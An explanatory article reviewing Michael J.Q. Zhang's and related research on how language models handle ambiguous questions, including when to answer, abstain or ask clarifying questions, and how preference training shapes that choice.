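# Michael J.Q. Zhang's Work on Ambiguous Requests and Teaching Language Models to Ask Clarifying Questions

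## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can respond

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable interpretation, each calling for a different response. For example, in "Who is the highest paid football player?", most of the world would take "football" to mean soccer, while most Americans would take it to mean the sport played in the National Football League (NFL). Michael J.Q. Zhang, a researcher in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), has written several papers on how large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should respond to such requests. Two of them are entirely about clarifying questions, which the model asks before answering to learn which interpretation the user meant.

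The football question comes from *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024). Its appendix includes three chatbots' replies from 21 May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Google's Gemini named Joe Burrow, quarterback of the Cincinnati Bengals, at $55 million. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, at about €72 million, and dated its figures to 2023. None of the three asked which sport the user meant.

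The replies differ for two reasons. GPT-4 and Gemini answered different questions, while GPT-4 and Claude both answered the question about soccer but gave different facts. Zhang's papers distinguish uncertainty about what the user meant from uncertainty about the correct answer. Clarifying questions mainly reduce the first kind, but Zhang and colleagues found that asking one can also help a model answer an unambiguous question correctly.

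Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognize ambiguous questions when prompted to judge the question itself, but still rarely ask for clarification. Giving a model retrieved documents made it less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

### Four ways to respond

A direct answer, given without first asking the user anything, takes the least effort if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the harm depends largely on whether the user can tell. A Bengals fan who gets Ronaldo will notice. But for another question in the same appendix, "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?", annotators found two answers, season 5 and season 7, and a viewer who gets "Season 7" has no sign that there was a choice. *Knowing but Not Showing* mainly criticizes the single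 best guess because the assumption stays hidden and the error can affect what the user decides next.

Guessing what an ambiguous question means works better for some users than for others. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) had GPT-3 answer questions directly. It gave the intended answer 51.8% of the time when they sampled the intended readings from annotators' interpretations of the questions, and 22.7% when they weighted every possible reading equally. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since one answer can't match several readings, but it also reflects what users with less common readings experience.

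Abstaining means declining to answer because confidence is too low. It protects the user from a wrong answer but gives them no other help. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that any system can reach an error rate of zero by always abstaining. Abstaining seems a poor choice for the football question, because a model might know the top earner in each sport and still have low confidence in either name as the answer.

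A multi-answer response, which the 2024 paper calls an "Overton" response, covers several interpretations at once. Here it would take two sentences, one for soccer and one for the NFL, and it is hard to see what a clarifying question would add. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be the better response when there are only a few interpretations, though they did not build a system that can choose it. The user has more to read as the number of interpretations and the length of each answer grow. The ambiguous questions in their test set average 3.7 answers each, which is a tolerable amount to read for names and dates but would not be for essays or computer programs. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that, in logs of real conversations with chatbots, assistants already gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns.

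A clarifying question requires the user to read it, reply and wait. Zhang and Choi note that a high-stakes setting may justify frequent questions and a time-sensitive one may not, so they don't assume that each request has one right answer to whether the model should ask. Asking can also cause worse problems than a short delay. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) faults earlier research for treating clarification as an effective remedy while overlooking the long, frustrating conversations it can cause. A question can also miss the ambiguity, or identify it and still lead to a wrong answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that clarification affects how users judge the assistant, and that understanding the question does not make the answer correct.

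Users currently do most of the clarifying. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* counted 15.6 times as many follow-up questions from users as from assistants. A fair comparison should therefore weigh the extra turn a clarifying question takes against the turns users spend correcting wrong guesses, and should also count the wrong guesses users never notice.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied dialogues in which one participant carried out another's instructions, and found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording and instead acted on a guess. The language models in the same study sometimes did ask. When people guessed, the unresolved ambiguities came up again later in the conversation and had to be cleared up then. That may work well when two people are working together and can see each other's mistakes, but it may work less well for a user who has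 one question and no way to check the answer.

### Why requests are ambiguous

People leave things out because it is efficient. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue from information theory that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous, provided that listeners can learn something about the meaning from context. A message that fixes its meaning without context has to carry enough information to distinguish that meaning from all the alternatives. If context has already ruled some of them out, part of that information is redundant, and a more efficient message omits it. The shorter message is then ambiguous when taken out of context. Ambiguity also saves effort, because speakers can reuse short, easy words for different meanings.

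Two friends in Cincinnati would understand the football question the same way, but a chatbot receives it from people everywhere, often with no information about who is asking or where they are. Zhang and colleagues say that asking clarifying questions matters particularly for language models because they serve a wide audience without the personal context that people usually have about each other.

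Cole and colleagues observe that people looking for information are more likely to ask ambiguous questions by accident, because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks "Who wins at the end of friday night lights?" may not know that there is a book, a film and a television series, and so has no reason to say which. Zhang and Choi sorted a sample of ambiguous inputs by cause. Among the factual questions, 48% contained a word or name with several referents, like Friday Night Lights. Another 44% had several valid answers. When asked what year West Germany won the World Cup, for example, the model replied "Which time?" West Germany won three times, and a list of the three years would surely have served the user better. In the remaining 8%, the literal question differed from the one the user probably meant. For example, the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film could be the actress's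 name or the character's full name.

A model should not ask a clarifying question just because a sentence has a second possible reading. Zhang and Choi give the example of "She's from Boston," which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but doesn't call for a question because one reading is much more likely. A system therefore needs to estimate how often people intend each reading.

### Zhang and his papers

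Zhang earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Washington and began a PhD in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020. He transferred to New York University in 2024, and his CV lists the PhD as running to spring 2026. Eunsol Choi advised his PhD at both universities. He interned at Google Research in the second half of 2022, hosted by Jeremy R. Cole and Bhuwan Dhingra, and at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in the summer of 2024, hosted by Valentina Pyatkin. All three have co-authored papers with him.

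Seven of his papers bear on ambiguous requests. They appeared at conferences on language processing (EMNLP and NAACL) and machine learning (ICLR and ICML), sometimes well after he and his co-authors first posted them:

- *SituatedQA* (2021), with Choi, on questions whose answers depend on time or place. Posted September 2021; EMNLP 2021, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award.
- *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, on when to abstain. Cole is the first of six authors and Zhang the second. Posted May 2023; EMNLP 2023.
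- *Clarify When Necessary*, with Choi, which introduces INTENT-SIM, a method of deciding when to ask by simulating users' replies. Posted November 2023; Findings of NAACL 2025.
- *Modeling Future Conversation Turns*, with W. Bradley Knox and Choi, on training a model to ask by looking at what a question leads to. Posted October 2024; ICLR 2025.
- *Diverging Preferences*, with eight co-authors including Pyatkin and Choi, on why annotators disagree about which response is better. Posted October 2024; ICML 2025.
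- *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, on language models that score other models' responses. Victor Wang is the first author, followed by Zhang and Choi. Posted March 2025; Findings of EMNLP 2025.
- *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, on what users' reactions in a conversation can teach a model. Yuhan Liu is the first author, again followed by Zhang and Choi. Posted July 2025; EMNLP 2025.

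Choi is an author of all but one of these, and Zhang is first author of four, so a good deal of "Zhang's work" is joint.

### Where the questions come from

To test a system on ambiguous questions, researchers need a record of each question's different answers. Much of this work draws on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that users typed into Google, with short answers that up to five annotators per question found in Wikipedia. The annotators had to decide what each question meant, and they sometimes disagreed. About 10% of the training questions and 42% of the development questions (a smaller set for checking progress) have more than one distinct answer. Some of these differences are trivial, such as giving the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier in kilograms or in pounds.

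For AmbigQA (2020), annotators went back over part of NQ-Open to look for ambiguous questions. They rewrote each ambiguous question as several separate questions, one for each reading, and answered them all. For example, one reading of "Where does the new fallout game take place?" is about Fallout 76, and its answer is Appalachia. The annotators judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to those as NQ-Open had. The test set that Zhang and colleagues use has 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous.

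NQ-Open and AmbigQA don't always agree about which questions are ambiguous. NQ-Open has two answers, Ray Charles and Jamie Foxx, to the question of who sings in the background of "Gold Digger", while AmbigQA marks the question as unambiguous and keeps only Foxx. Conversely, AmbigQA counts the date of the first Soviet atomic test as ambiguous because "when" could call for 29 August 1949 or for 7:00 a.m., though hardly anyone who asks wants the hour. An "ambiguous" label is therefore one annotator's judgment about what somebody might conceivably mean, and is little guide to what people usually mean. To address this, Zhang and Choi take the possible readings from AmbigQA and use the original NQ-Open answers as a sample of the likely ones.

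*SituatedQA* studies questions whose answers depend on when or where the user asked, even though the wording doesn't mention it. Zhang and Choi estimated that roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions are like this. For time-dependent questions, annotators recorded when an answer holds, then added other periods and the answers for them. For place-dependent questions, the researchers mostly took questions that named a location, removed it, and collected other locations and their answers. The football question depends on time as well as the sport, since the top salary changes from year to year.

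These are all short factual questions with answers of a few words, so a program can easily score them by checking for the expected name or date. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they are common in real use and because the task doesn't specify in advance what the model would need to ask about. Requests like "help me write to my landlord" have no comparable list of right answers, and results on trivia may not carry over to them.

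### How a chat model learns from preferences

A chat model begins as a base model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then continue this training on requests paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If those responses always answer directly, this step doesn't train the model to ask clarifying questions.

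Next, annotators read a conversation and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn. A preference label records which of two candidates an annotator judged better. Annotators cannot judge everything a model might write, so developers commonly use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a response and returns a score. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a public reward model, was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons. In the last stage, optimization, the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

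Zhang and colleagues optimize with a shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which can learn from pairs of responses without a reward model. Given a conversation h, a preferred response p and a rejected response r, DPO adjusts the model so as to raise this quantity:

log σ( β log [π(p|h) / π₀(p|h)] − β log [π(r|h) / π₀(r|h)] )

Here π(p|h) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response p after conversation h, and π₀(p|h) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the copy. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the two terms cancel. After that, the quantity rises only as p gains probability relative to r.

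Whether the formula favors answering or asking depends entirely on which response is labeled p. Suppose the candidates for the football question are a confident paragraph about Ronaldo and the question "Do you mean soccer or American football?" In standard practice, the annotator chooses between them before the user has replied to the question. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models learn to guess because annotators never see what the question would have led to, and so prefer the complete answer even when it presumes too much.

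## Deciding whether to answer, abstain or ask

A model that does not always guess needs to estimate when a guess is likely to be wrong and whether asking the user would help. Cole and colleagues score each request to decide whether the model should abstain, and Zhang and Choi do so to decide whether it should ask.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Cole and colleagues start from an idealized system that answers in two steps. It turns the question into a formal database query, then runs the query on a store of facts. Either step can go wrong: several queries may fit the question, or the store may lack the fact. In symbols:

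P(a|q) = Σ_d P(a|d) P(d|q)

Here q is the question, d is one interpretation of it, and a is an answer. P(d|q) is the probability that the user meant d, and P(a|d) is the probability that a is the right answer to d. Uncertainty about the question means that P(d|q) is spread over several interpretations, while uncertainty about the answer means that P(a|d) is spread over several answers.

Suppose a model answering the football question puts a probability of 0.6 on soccer and 0.4 on the NFL. It is 90% sure of Ronaldo if the user meant soccer, and Ronaldo cannot be right for the NFL, so it gives Ronaldo a total probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54. The model's best answer to a clear question about an obscure village might also get 0.54. If the model asks the football fan which sport they meant and they say "soccer", the probability for Ronaldo rises to 0.9, but a clarifying question would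 not help with the village because that question is already clear.

Both papers call uncertainty about the answer "epistemic", but they use different names for uncertainty about the question. Cole and colleagues call it "denotational" and say in a footnote that they do not address "aleatoric" uncertainty. Six months later, Zhang and Choi cited that paper but called uncertainty about the question "aleatoric", a word for randomness in the outcome itself. Most later papers do the same, though it is an odd label for something a user can clear up in one reply.

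### Four measures of confidence

Language models do not write a formal query on the way to an answer, so nobody can read the two probabilities off them directly. Cole and colleagues approximated the two steps by prompting a model to write out an interpretation of an ambiguous question and then answer that. They compared four confidence scores:

- Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer, multiplied up token by token. It can mislead when the same answer has several wordings, because each wording gets only part of the probability.
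- Self-verification gives the model a list of its own sampled answers and asks whether its top answer is true. The score is the probability of the word "True".
- Sampling repetition is the share of ten sampled answers that match the top answer, meaning the one the model gives with randomness switched off.
- Sampling diversity is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples.

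For example, suppose seven of the ten samples match the top answer, Ronaldo, and the other three name Mbappé, Messi and Burrow. Repetition is 0.7. There are four distinct answers, so diversity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Despite its name, diversity is higher when the samples vary less. If the last three samples had all named Burrow, repetition would still be 0.7 and diversity would be 0.8. Neither score reflects the fact that Burrow plays a different sport.

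Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM and compared the scores using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On questions that AmbigQA marks as unambiguous, likelihood did about as well as repetition (0.843 against 0.830), and self-verification did much worse (0.712). On AmbigQA itself, likelihood fell to 0.731, while repetition barely changed, at 0.821. Diversity scored 0.767.

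A more practical measure is the share of questions a system can answer if it must get at least 80% of those answers right and can abstain on the rest. On AmbigQA, this share rose from 17.4% with likelihood to 26.2% with repetition. With Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained to follow instructions, it rose from 27.3% to 52.9%. The extra training made the model more accurate but its likelihoods a worse guide to which answers were right, so counting samples helped more with Flan-PaLM, the model closer to a chatbot. Each sample takes extra computation, but most of the benefit doesn't require all ten. Three samples gave an AUROC of 0.769 on AmbigQA, and five gave 0.801.

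These results depend on a generous definition of "correct". An answer counted if it matched any of the annotated interpretations, even if the user meant a different one. A stricter version compared the answer with the interpretation closest to the one the model had written down, and repetition still scored higher, 0.812 to 0.724. But this version still relied on the model's interpretation rather than the user's. The scores therefore measure whether the model correctly answered some reasonable version of the question, which is much more useful for deciding when to abstain than for deciding when to ask.

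Cole and colleagues also tried to predict directly whether AmbigQA labels a question ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, while always answering "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. They explain this by saying that nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous, since people rarely mean to leave anything out. On this view, ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the question. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" normally wants to know the host country, but a fan who lives there may want the cities. "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" looks complete, but the answer depends on the date.

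Bad labels in AmbigQA probably contributed. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, checked AmbigQA by hand to build a cleaner set of 100 questions. They rejected, for example, "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which AmbigQA counts as ambiguous because annotators had added three different dates to it.

### Asking only when it would help

Low confidence is a reason to abstain, but it isn't enough to justify asking a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi wanted a score that is high when the direct answer is wrong and the user's reply would fix it. If the direct answer was already right, asking wastes the user's time. If the model lacks the fact, the user has to reply and still gets a wrong answer. This happened often, with GPT-3 getting 38% of the ambiguous factual questions wrong even after clarification.

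In a three-step pipeline, the system first decides whether to ask a clarifying question, then asks it, then answers based on the user's reply. In the paper's example, a user asks "Who won the US open?" and a direct answer would be Novak Djokovic. If the system asks "Which event?" and the user replies "Women's Singles", the answer becomes Coco Gauff.

An interaction budget caps how often the system can ask. With a budget of 10%, the system asks about the tenth of requests with the highest scores and answers the rest directly. Zhang and Choi measure accuracy over all requests and compare the improvement with the gain from asking every time. With a 10% budget, choosing requests at random should capture 10% of that gain. They also report AUROC, but here the positive cases are the requests on which clarification improves the result.

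To test the first step alone, they had GPT-3.5 write the clarifying questions and the users' replies. They gave it every annotated interpretation, so its questions could target the real ambiguity. A chatbot has no such list, so its questions would presumably help less.

### How INTENT-SIM works

INTENT-SIM estimates uncertainty about the question by simulating the user. The model writes one clarifying question, then generates ten replies to it as if it were the user. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the replies in pairs and groups those that mean the same. The score is the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread:

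H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. One example is "There, on the trunk", which the model has to translate into French. It asks what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the replies mean awards won and 20% mean nominations, which gives 0.50. If all ten replies agreed, the entropy would be zero. A system on a tight budget would therefore ask about the trunk first.

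Zhang and Choi compared INTENT-SIM with likelihood, with "self-ask" (the model judges whether it needs a follow-up question) and with answer sampling, which computes the same entropy over ten direct answers instead of ten simulated replies. Besides factual questions, they tested translation and language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were GPT-3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The AUROC values were:

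| Task and model | Likelihood | Self-ask | Answer sampling | INTENT-SIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.547 | 0.371 | 0.531 | 0.512 |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.416 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.531* |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.525 | 0.544* |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.590 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.628* |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

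INTENT-SIM is best in four of the six settings, and its lead is statistically significant in the three marked with asterisks. But all its values lie between 0.50 and 0.63, so even its best result is only modestly better than guessing. That result, on questions with GPT-3, is nearly a tie with answer sampling, and the two methods reach identical accuracy at budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. This casts some doubt on the theory behind INTENT-SIM, because answer sampling doesn't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

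According to the 2023 preprint's abstract, INTENT-SIM doubled the gain from random selection with a 10% budget. The published abstract omits this claim, though the results are the same in both versions. Across the six settings, INTENT-SIM captured between 6% and 24% of the possible gain, about 14% on average, while random selection would capture 10%. It more than doubled the gain from random selection in only one setting, inference with the smaller Llama 2.

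In the preprint, Zhang and Choi attributed the low AUROC values to the small number of samples. Ten replies can be grouped in only 42 combinations of group sizes, so many requests get the same score. The published version omits this explanation. The values may also be low because the entropy depends only on what the user might have meant, while the target also depends on whether the model can answer once it knows which meaning was intended. An obscure question with two readings gets a high score even if the model couldn't answer either one.

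The simulated users are also limited to readings that the model generates. *Knowing but Not Showing* compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people found in the same questions. Most models found uncertainty about identity more often than people did, and uncertainty about scope much less often.

### What newer models have changed

Researchers have since tried the same ideas on much stronger models than PaLM, GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are now obsolete. Measuring how much the possible interpretations of a request vary has held up better than measuring how much the answers vary, though neither is reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when to ask.

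The best evidence for using readings rather than answers comes from Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*. Earlier methods had a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one and compare the answers. Nahum and colleagues skip the answers, group the clarified versions by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Their method is close to INTENT-SIM, but it gets readings by rewriting the question instead of simulating replies. Across three datasets, their best version had an average AUROC of 0.633 for detecting ambiguous inputs, against 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it needed far less computation. But on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an answer-based method was slightly ahead, 0.720 to 0.715.

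Their examples show that comparing answers can be misleading. In one, the question is whether the bomber Memphis Belle was the first to do something. The model produced six readings, including the first B-17 to complete 25 missions and the first to bring its crew home. It answered "No" to all of them, so comparing the answers would suggest that the question was unambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues also tested the scores as a rule for when to ask. On AmbigQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65.9% of the time if it never asked and 74.0% if it always did. With their method, it asked about 13.3% of the questions and was right 68.3% of the time, which is about 30% of the possible gain. It did nearly as well (67.9%) when they counted the clarified versions without grouping them, and it asked about only 6.9% of the questions. Both methods did much better than choosing at random which questions to ask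 about. But the researchers tested every annotated reading, including rare ones, and gave the model a perfectly clarified question whenever it asked, so real users would probably benefit less.

More recently, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that repeated answers can be a misleading sign of confidence. Models given an ambiguous question can settle on one reading and repeat it, so the samples agree and uncertainty looks low even though the question is still unclear. For example, a model that always takes "football" to mean soccer could name Ronaldo ten times out of ten. For some models, asking for their confidence in words detected this kind of uncertainty better than checking whether their answers agreed.

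Models also repeat the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found difficult science questions on which every run gave the same wrong answer, and concluded that no confidence signal it tested was reliable alone for deciding when to defer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three samples was the weakest signal for both models tested, with AUROC values of 0.765 and 0.790. For four of the nine DeepSeek errors examined, the extra samples all agreed with the wrong answer. Cole and colleagues found the reverse ranking for PaLM, with self-verification the worst signal, although three samples gave a weaker signal than ten in their tests.

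Disagreement among sampled answers can also mislead. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about how many levels a game has, with at least two valid answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on the variety of sampled answers estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Uncertainty scores did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty even when combined, but adding an ambiguity classifier improved error prediction.

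### When the model knows only one reading

Tang and colleagues address the other part of Zhang and Choi's target, which is whether the model could answer after clarification. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the second answer has no choice to make, so they count a question as ambiguous for a particular model only if that model can reliably answer at least two of its readings.

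They used this standard to test INTENT-SIM and three other scores on two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Most of the four scores did little better than guessing. Their own method, CircleClar, has the model list every plausible answer and write a clarified question for each. It then asks the model each clarified question ten times and keeps the original answer if at least six of the replies match it. The system abstains if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks the user to clarify if two or more remain.

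CircleClar chose among the three actions better than the alternatives in most settings. One alternative, the method from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), shows a model its own sampled answers before it decides. It mostly did about as well as always taking the same action. The comparison somewhat favors CircleClar, because Tang and colleagues built the reference labels with a stricter version of its repeat-and-check test. CircleClar's advantage also shrinks with stronger models. With GPT-5.5 on the cleaned questions, prompting once for all plausible answers recovered the right set about as well as the whole procedure.

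The rule is open to objection. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson" to someone asking about the 1967 one, and the user might never learn that the question had another reading. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer. The measure also gives every remaining answer equal weight, so an unlikely reading can trigger a question just as a common one can. Zhang and Choi designed their task to avoid questions prompted by unlikely readings.

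None of these scores accounts for how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests newer methods that weigh the benefit of an answer against the burden of another turn. One of them, SAGE, tracks which details of a task are uncertain and asks only if settling one is worth the interruption. Drawing ten or more samples also takes time, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that medical question answering needs a faster estimate. *CLAIM* (2026) still lists reliably deciding when to ask as one of the core difficulties of clarification.

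Some of the trouble may come from treating ambiguity as a yes-or-no label. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 50 descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued", by how open to interpretation they were. Individual raters often disagreed, but descriptions with higher average ratings also drew more distinct interpretations from other participants. The researchers then had a language model generate ten interpretations of each description and measured how much they differed. This score correlated at 0.74 with the average human rating. The descriptions ranged by design from very specific to very vague, which makes them easier to rank than questions people type into Google. The system built on the score asks a clarifying question first when a description is very vague, but proposes an interpretation before asking when the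 description is in the middle range.

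## Why preference labels and automatic judges count against asking

A score that detects ambiguity doesn't make a chat model ask clarifying questions unless its training also rewards asking. Zhang and colleagues speculate that training mostly rewards complete answers because annotators give their preferences after a single turn, before they see what a clarifying question leads to.

A direct test of this hypothesis would have people compare a clarifying question with a direct answer twice, before and after seeing what the question led to. Zhang and colleagues simulated their annotators, so they did not run this test. The other evidence is indirect, and much of it shows only that models rarely ask. That could have other causes, such as supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer directly.

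### When annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of human preference labels, mostly on requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

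The researchers read samples of these disagreements and labeled the causes, often more than one for each. Underspecified tasks were a cause of 20% of the MultiPref disagreements and 22% of the HelpSteer2 ones, or roughly 8% and 5% of all pairs. Disagreement about length was about twice as common. In one underspecified case, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt and asked what to do next.

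So people reading the same request often want different things. But this doesn't show that annotators mark down clarifying questions, because the researchers used this category for pairs of responses that each address a different valid reading.

Much of the disagreement disappears before a reward model sees it, because developers usually keep only the majority's choice for each pair. A common type of reward model, called Bradley-Terry, gives responses A and B the scores rA and rB and converts the difference into a probability:

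P(A preferred to B) = logistic(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A answers the football question for soccer, B answers it for the NFL, and three of four annotators prefer A. If the reward model trained on all four votes, the best fit would be a 0.75 probability that A is preferred, or a score difference of about 1.1. The majority label records only that A won, as it would after a unanimous vote, so training keeps pushing the probability toward 1. The chat model then gets a clearly higher score for guessing soccer.

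The same problem appeared in experiments on HelpSteer2. A reward model that predicts 1-to-5 scores from combined labels scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 1.22 points apart when annotators diverged.

*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that learns from every annotator's label, including ties and slight preferences. For each response, the model predicts a mean and a variance, which represents how much people would differ about the response. It treats a pair of responses as divisive when their means are close and their variances are large. On MultiPref, its AUROC for spotting disagreement was 0.615, against 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for one trained on every vote. It was also as good as those models at picking the response that annotators preferred. Developers could not rely on it alone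 to find the requests that call for a clarifying question, because 0.615 is only modestly better than guessing and a large variance may mean that people disagree about length.

### How automatic judges score a question

Developers often compare chat models by having an LLM judge score their responses. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judge prompt on MultiPref. The judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same rate as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1%).

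They also tested how a language-model judge scores different responses to ambiguity. They took underspecified requests from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and used GPT-4o to separate multi-answer responses from clarifying ones. The judge gave multi-answer responses an average of 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying responses 6.94. Like a single-turn annotator, it scored each question before any user had replied. The result fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence of how people would label the same responses. The multi-answer responses may also have deserved their higher scores because covering several readings was more useful.

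The researchers used a reward model to rank the 1,024 real user requests in the WildBench benchmark by how divisive the responses to them were likely to be, then read the top 50. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost five of the six head-to-head comparisons. Six cases from the most divisive end of one benchmark are far too few to estimate how often asking loses, but they show that training a model to ask could lower its benchmark score.

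Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from such benchmarks. That would end the penalty for asking, but it would also remove many of the requests on which a model could earn credit for asking well.

### What the user's next message adds

A single-turn label leaves out how the user reacts, which chat logs often record. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to study whether models could learn from messages such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In the 109 conversations they annotated by hand, more than half of users' messages in later turns contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

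In one experiment relevant to the cause, they took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one that also used the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, the replacement that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, but 48% when it was also given the complaint.

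The answers were identical in both comparisons, so the change came from what the reward model was given. Without the user's next message, it gave less credit to an answer that took account of what the user had wanted. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, but it falls short of a test because the scorer was a model, the responses were answers rather than clarifying questions, and the better-informed answers won no more than half the comparisons when the complaint was visible.

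Training on this feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on replacements from each set of conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, handwritten questions, using the complaints improved the score in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, using them lowered the score in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8, for Mistral trained on WildChat. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clearer, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely.

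Praise also doesn't reliably show which responses are good. Many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to get harmful content, in which users encouraged the model to continue. Developers therefore can't replace annotators' labels with a count of responses users liked.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the gap between detecting ambiguity and acting on it. They tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test, the model judged whether the question was ambiguous. In another, it answered the question, and a second model checked whether the response asked for clarification. The results for six of the models, without retrieved documents, were:

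| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

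Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. Some of these results are weak evidence that the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, and Claude Haiku asked slightly more often about the clear questions. Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly in the second test, which probably discouraged them from asking.

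They attribute the gap to training that rewards answers and gives models no incentive to reveal uncertainty. They argue for this explanation but don't test it, for example by comparing a model before and after preference training. Their measurements therefore show that the gap exists, but not what causes it.

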